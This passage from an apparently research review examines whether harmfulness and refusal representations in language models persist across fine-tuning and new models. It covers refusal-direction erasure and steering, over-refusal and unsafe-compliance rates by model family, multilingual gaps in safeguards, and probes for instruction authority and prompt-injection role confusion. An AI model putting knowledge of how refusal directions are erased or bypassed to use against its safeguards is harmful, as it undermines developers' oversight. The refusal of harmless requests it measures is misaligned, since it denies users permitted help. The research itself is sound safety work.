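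The model may also not understand the requests. The prompts were machine-translated, and the checks relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages tested. Ivanova was least confident about Bashkir. The study counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, including any confused answers to badly translated requests. The silhouette scores fit this explanation, falling from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Asking the model to translate or summarise the same requests would show whether it fails to understand them or understands them but fails to register their harm.

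### Refusal behaviour within model families

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tests 21 open models on four collections of prompts and reports that refusal behaviour is stable within model families. One might expect this if representations depended mainly on family. On OR-Bench, which contains both toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, the claim holds in some cases but not in others.

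| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0.1% | 15.7% |

The three Qwen2.5 models behave alike, but the Llama models differ from one another. Llama-3.3-70B refuses harmless requests about as rarely as Qwen does and answers more harmful ones than any of the smaller Llama models. The differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusing harmless requests and 0.14 for answering harmful ones), as expected with so few generations in each family.

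Al Hasan and Biswas infer that post-training shapes refusal more than architecture or size does. The distilled 32B model supports this better than the comparison between families, because DeepSeek made it from the same base model as Qwen2.5-32B. One of the two answered 15.7 percent of the harmful requests unsafely, and the other answered none unsafely. Tsatsos's probe, trained on that base model, still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in both descendants. Models can therefore share a readable signal of harm and still differ greatly in how often they answer harmful requests unsafely.

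The figures for harmful answers are less reliable than those for refusals. Across the 21 models, two judge models' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their estimates of how often each gave harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.356. On another collection of prompts, one judge found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11 percent of toxic prompts, while the other found 1.12 percent. This tenfold disagreement matters little compared with the DeepSeek results, but one that large could easily change the ranking of the safer models.

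### Model size

Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues' coupling method reduced harmful compliance in models with 7 to 8 billion and 70 to 72 billion parameters. These results show that the same procedure works at different sizes, but not whether the representation becomes clearer, splits into more concepts or changes its role as models grow.

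A few results hint that the representations change with model size. Tsatsos's harm probe was more accurate in the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 than in the 14-billion one. Wollschläger and colleagues found that as cones of refusal directions grew larger, they lost their effect more quickly in smaller models. The behavioural evidence is no clearer. *Code Red!* (2025), which tested models on harmful programming requests, found that larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers, though Llama-3.3-70B was an exception. It describes refusal as largely independent of size.

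Representations may also be less stable in larger models. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked directions for factuality and ethics in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. During some conversations with the two larger models, statements that had scored as factual came to score as not factual, and vice versa. The smallest model showed little reliable change. The study can't separate the effect of size from that of the smallest model's weaker grasp of context. It didn't cover refusal or harmfulness, but if those representations also shift during long conversations with a capable model, a direction computed from single requests could fail in the same way.

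Most of the detailed evidence on harmfulness, refusal and users comes from open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The largest model in the four-model comparison has 20 billion, and the user vectors come from models with 7 and 8 billion. None of these experiments varies size while keeping training data and post-training the same, so a difference between a small and a large model could come from any of the three. Proprietary frontier models are harder to assess because outside researchers can observe their replies but not their hidden states. Their developers would have to test whether harmfulness has a readable direction, whether refusal depends on that direction, and whether a map from a smaller model in the same family would locate it.

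## What it would take for these concepts to persist in a changed model

A developer who looks for the old harmfulness direction in a new model assumes that the new model has a counterpart for it. It may not, if it divides up the world differently. The same problem arises for any artificial agent whose goal refers to parts of its own model of the world, as de Blanc pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. (An ontology here is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains.)

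De Blanc's worked example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. Its goal is to stand at the right end. When it discovers that the corridor has five squares, it must translate the goal. His method looks for the mapping between the two corridors that lets each model best predict what happens in the other. The table shows the result. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, standing in the third of the four squares.

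| Square in new corridor | Counterpart in old corridor | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly because both corridors have a right end. The other goal doesn't, because one new square falls between two old ones. The mapping gives that square half the value, and the agent cannot check whether half is right.

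Safety training connects refusal to whatever internal quantities a language model happens to have, since the model has no goals written out over a list of states. Later training can change those quantities or the connection. A model trained from scratch inherits neither the quantities nor the connection, so its developers have to repeat the refusal training. They can reuse what they learned from the old model only if the two models have similar concepts.

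### Reasons to expect shared concepts

*Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". On this view, only a small summary of any system matters to things far away from it. For example, the pressure of a gas on its container depends on the number of molecules, their energy and the volume, but hardly at all on where each molecule is. Any system that learns to predict the world should therefore come to use such summaries, whatever its design. If the hypothesis is right, a new model will probably contain most of the concepts that people and older models use, and developers can expect to find them.

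Persistence is more plausible for some concepts than for others. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, one reader argued that useful concepts need not be unique, since languages, cultures and academic fields all use different ones. Another expected the hypothesis to hold better for trees than for justice, because the human concept of justice depends on instincts with a particular evolutionary history. Harm seems to fall between the two, because it includes physical injuries such as a broken leg as well as insults, whose harmfulness depends on people.

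Wentworth replied that natural concepts are discrete. In his view, people can lack a concept, as tropical islanders may lack the concept of snow, or divide it more finely, but nobody has one that is only slightly different from another person's. A comment on *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, apparently also his, is more cautious about values. It gives at least 85 percent probability to the claim that the things people care about are natural concepts, but is less certain that "human values" is one.

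*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this research, separates the mathematical account of what makes a concept natural from the claim that many systems learn similar concepts. On the mathematical side, *Natural Latents* (2025) studies hidden variables that satisfy two conditions. First, someone who knows the variable learns nothing more about one observation from another. Second, each observation is enough to work out the variable. For two long series of tosses of the same bent coin, the coin's bias satisfies both conditions. Someone who knows the bias can't learn anything about one series from the other, and either series reveals the bias. If an old theory uses variables like this, they can be translated into a new theory that explains the same observations.

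Harm appears to satisfy only the second condition. A reader could tell that harm was involved from either a request for a poison or a hospital report on its victim. But a reader who already knew this could still learn a lot about the report from the request, such as which poison to expect. A model that predicts text well therefore needs a concept of the particular poison. Harm in general could remain recoverable from such concepts even if the model does not use it in its computations.

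### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its tests

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) similarly argues that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. More capable models should therefore have more similar representations, and a simple function should be able to translate between them.

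For an idealised type of learner, Huh and colleagues derive what the common representation would be. The similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ would depend on how often they occur together:

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

If "poison" and "hospital" each occur in 1 percent of passages and both occur in 0.1 percent, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3. This derivation assumes that every observation contains all the information about the event behind it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for abstract ideas, since no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

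For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared each image–caption pair's nearest neighbours in the two models. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision model, but the overlap reached only 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. That is about 16 times the chance level for ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs. They leave open whether it indicates strong or weak agreement.

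Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates many such scores. Models with more numbers in each hidden state score higher by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole procedure, and found the score $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

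$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

For example, a small model with a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 has a corrected score of 0.20. A large model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 has the same corrected score, so the apparent gain from size disappears. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs converges.

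This conclusion may depend on the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend stayed positive when they compared fixed layers instead. They also argue that shared neighbours become rarer in larger test sets at least partly because the nearest neighbours are closer together. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

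The dispute matters for harmfulness because a direction may not transfer between models that agree only about neighbours. For example, a row of requests, ordered from harmless to harmful, could lie along a straight line in one model and around three quarters of a circle in another. Every request would have the same neighbours in both models, but a single direction would order them only in the first. A harmfulness direction has to separate requests about very different subjects, so it depends on the overall arrangement. These studies also compare ordinary images and captions, and two models could agree closely on those and still differ on harm.

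### Three tests of persistence

After a model changes, researchers can ask whether they can still decode a concept, whether it corresponds to the old concept, and whether it still guides the same behaviour.

To test decoding, they train a new probe on the changed model and check that it outperforms a classifier that uses only the text. To test correspondence, they keep the old direction $v$ and fit a map $N$ from the new model's hidden states to the old model's. A text with hidden state $h'$ in the new model then has the score

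$$s = v \cdot N h'$$

which should still separate harmful from harmless requests. For a fine-tuned model, researchers can also try the old direction without a map.

The map between models has to be fitted on different data from the directions it transfers, as with refusal directions mapped between architectures. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which uses directions from small models to steer large ones, points out that another study fitted its map on the same data as its steering vectors. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on one set of concepts and tests it by steering with other concepts that share no word stems with the first set. One of its controls is a rotation fitted to wrongly paired concepts, which is a stricter baseline than the random rotation used in the comparison of user vectors. The texts used to fit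 the map also need to vary along the direction being transferred, or they can't determine where it goes in the other model.

To test whether a concept guides the same behaviour in both models, researchers intervene on it in each and compare the effects, using random and unrelated directions as controls. A concept can pass the other two tests and fail this one. Suppose an old model's hidden state has two numbers, $a$ for harmfulness and $b$ for alarming words, and the model refuses if $a$ is above 2. The new model holds the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$, but it refuses if $b$ is large.

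| Request | Old state | Old model | New state | Harmfulness through the map | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | (0, 0) | Answers | (0, 0) | 0 | Answers |
| Kill a Python process | (0, 4) | Answers | (−4, 0) | 0 | Refuses |
| Politely worded plan to cheat a pensioner | (4, 0) | Refuses | (0, 4) | 4 | Answers |
| Murder a neighbour | (4, 4) | Refuses | (−4, 4) | 4 | Refuses |

Harmfulness can be decoded perfectly from the new model, and a map fitted on other texts would recover it exactly. But erasing it stops both of the old model's refusals and neither of the new model's. A safety test with only the bread and murder requests would not distinguish the two models.

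DeepSeek's distilled 32B model may be a real example, since it answered many harmful requests even though the harm probe still worked in it. But no one erased the direction in that model, so researchers don't know whether harmfulness lost its influence on refusal or whether the model had become more willing to answer.

### Harmfulness compared with refusal

Harmfulness should be more likely than refusal to persist because it describes the world, and the next model will have to predict similar texts. Refusal is a response that developers train. If a company decided that its assistant should answer questions about lethal doses, its next model would refuse less often, but the doses would still be lethal. The reasons Huh and colleagues give for convergence therefore apply much more to harmfulness than to refusal.

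The evidence from training fits this argument. Base models' hidden states already contained information about harm, but OLMo-3's base model had only a weak precursor of the later refusal direction. The drift measured after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because a direction that mixes harmfulness and refusal can rotate even when only refusal weakens.

The argument covers decoding and perhaps correspondence, but not guidance. Representing harm helps a model predict text, but declining harmful requests does not, so refusal and its connection to the harm representation both come from later training. A developer could therefore find the same harmfulness direction in every new model and still have to check each time that refusal depends on it.

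There are also reasons to doubt that the concept of harmfulness will persist. Researchers have mostly compared transformers trained on overlapping web text, and these similarities might explain why the models agree, even if there is no natural concept of harm. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern, that researchers favour systems that resemble people and designs that suit the available hardware. These concerns matter less for the next model in the same family, which will probably have a similar design and data, than for a model that learns mainly from simulations or its own experience. Agreement among today's models is little evidence about what that kind of model would represent. Training similar models on deliberately different texts would help to show whether the agreement comes from overlapping data or from a natural concept of harm.

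Shared labels can also make a probe work in several models. Many studies draw their harmful requests from the same few collections, such as AdvBench, so the probe may be detecting the style of those collections in each model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the Platonic hypothesis, connects this kind of difficulty with the disjunction problem. If a hidden state responds both to harmful requests and to requests that only look harmful, we need some basis for deciding whether it represents "harmful" or "harmful or harmful-looking". Similarity between models can't settle this, since two models may make the same mistake. The critique recommends studying how a system uses its representations, which is what the guidance test does.

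A more capable model might also divide harm into finer concepts, such as illegality, injury to others and risks that people accept for themselves. An old model might give similar harmfulness scores to a climber's question about a dangerous route and a stalker's question about a victim's route home. If the new model separates these cases, the old direction may map to a mixture of several new ones, like the square between two old squares in de Blanc's corridor. Refusing in proportion to that mixture could be wrong for both requests.

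Wentworth responds to this kind of worry by arguing that people can learn more about a concept without losing it. They still called trees trees after discovering that they were made of cells. That discovery didn't change which things were trees, but learning more about harm often changes what counts as harmful. For example, people once considered leaded petrol safe. If a model learned that it wasn't, its labels would differ from its predecessor's, and the decoding and correspondence tests would count that improvement as a loss of the concept. Researchers would have to examine the individual differences to tell whether the model's understanding had improved or the concept had drifted.

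### The user as the party served

The user representations that researchers have found describe a person in the conversation, including their age, gender and apparent intent. Finding these attributes doesn't show that a model also represents whose instructions it should follow or whose interests it should serve.

The difference matters when an assistant talks to other people on behalf of a principal, the person it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) studies such assistants. An assistant negotiating rent for a tenant, for example, should protect the tenant's private information from the landlord. Existing benchmarks for these assistants usually treat the principal and the conversation partner as a single user. A probe for age or intent could work equally well on the landlord, so its success wouldn't show whether the assistant was working for the tenant or the landlord.

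Following someone's instructions is also different from serving their interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes the chain of command in a 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, in which the company's instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model declines to give a user information about a competitor's product. This obeys the chain of command but, under the law of agency, breaches the model's duty of loyalty to the user. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that people who talk to an assistant for a long time can't reliably tell whether its replies serve them or the developer's interest in keeping them engaged.

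Researchers have begun to look for representations of authority. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts with two incompatible instructions, such as to write at least ten sentences and to write fewer than five. In one group of prompts, the system prompt contained one instruction and the user's message contained the other. In three other groups, the user's message contained both and attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. Probes could predict which instruction the model would follow, with an AUC above 0.89. The probe directions for the last three groups resembled one another, but the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to them, so the probes did not find a general concept of authority, if the model has one.

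The perpendicular directions are weak evidence that there is no such concept, because different directions can come from the method as well as from the concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts in which the system prompt and the user made incompatible demands about format or style. They computed directions in three ways from the same conflicts in the same model, and the average cosines between them were only 0.02 to 0.30. Llama followed the system prompt in only 10 percent of conflicts, yet the best probe predicted which side would win with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier that knew only which conflict it was and how the prompt was worded reached 0.80. On Garg's scale, with a ceiling of 1, the probe therefore covered 85 percent of the distance from 0.80 to 1.

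Steering gave a different ranking of the directions. On four of the conflicts, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2 percent of coherent replies without steering. Steering with the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised this only to 15.6 percent, while steering with the average of four directions, one from each conflict, raised it to 53.0 percent. A persistence test that selected the most accurate probe would have missed most of this effect.

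Neither study shows that the model represents who has authority. Both apply their probes to the hidden state just before the reply, so the probes may detect only which instruction the model is about to follow, much as a refusal direction detects a coming refusal. A model could encode which instruction it will follow in every conflict without representing whose instruction should take priority. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into identifying the instructions, deciding which ones take priority, and acting on that decision, and the probes concern the end of this process.

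*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses probes for whether a model represents text as belonging to the system, the user or the assistant. It reports that how strongly the model represents a text as system text depends more on the text's position than on its formal label. Position would be a fragile basis for authority, because developers could change it by rearranging their prompts.

Authority also affects models' behaviour less consistently than harm does. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight models against a control condition in which both instructions came from the user. Moving one instruction to the system prompt made three models more likely to follow it and three less likely, and had almost no effect on the other two. In the Gemma 4 family, the effect rose from −0.03 in the smallest model to +0.45 in the largest. This suggests that respect for the system prompt depends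 on the model and its training, and gives little reason to expect a new model to acquire it just by learning to predict text.

These experiments all concern whose instructions a model follows. To find out whether a model also represents whose interests it serves, researchers could give an assistant the same conversation between a tenant and a landlord twice, changing only which of them it acts for. Directions for age and gender should give the same readings for each person both times, while a direction for the party served should switch from one person to the other. If steering along that direction also changed whose private information the assistant protected, researchers would have a concept of the served party to test again in the next model.
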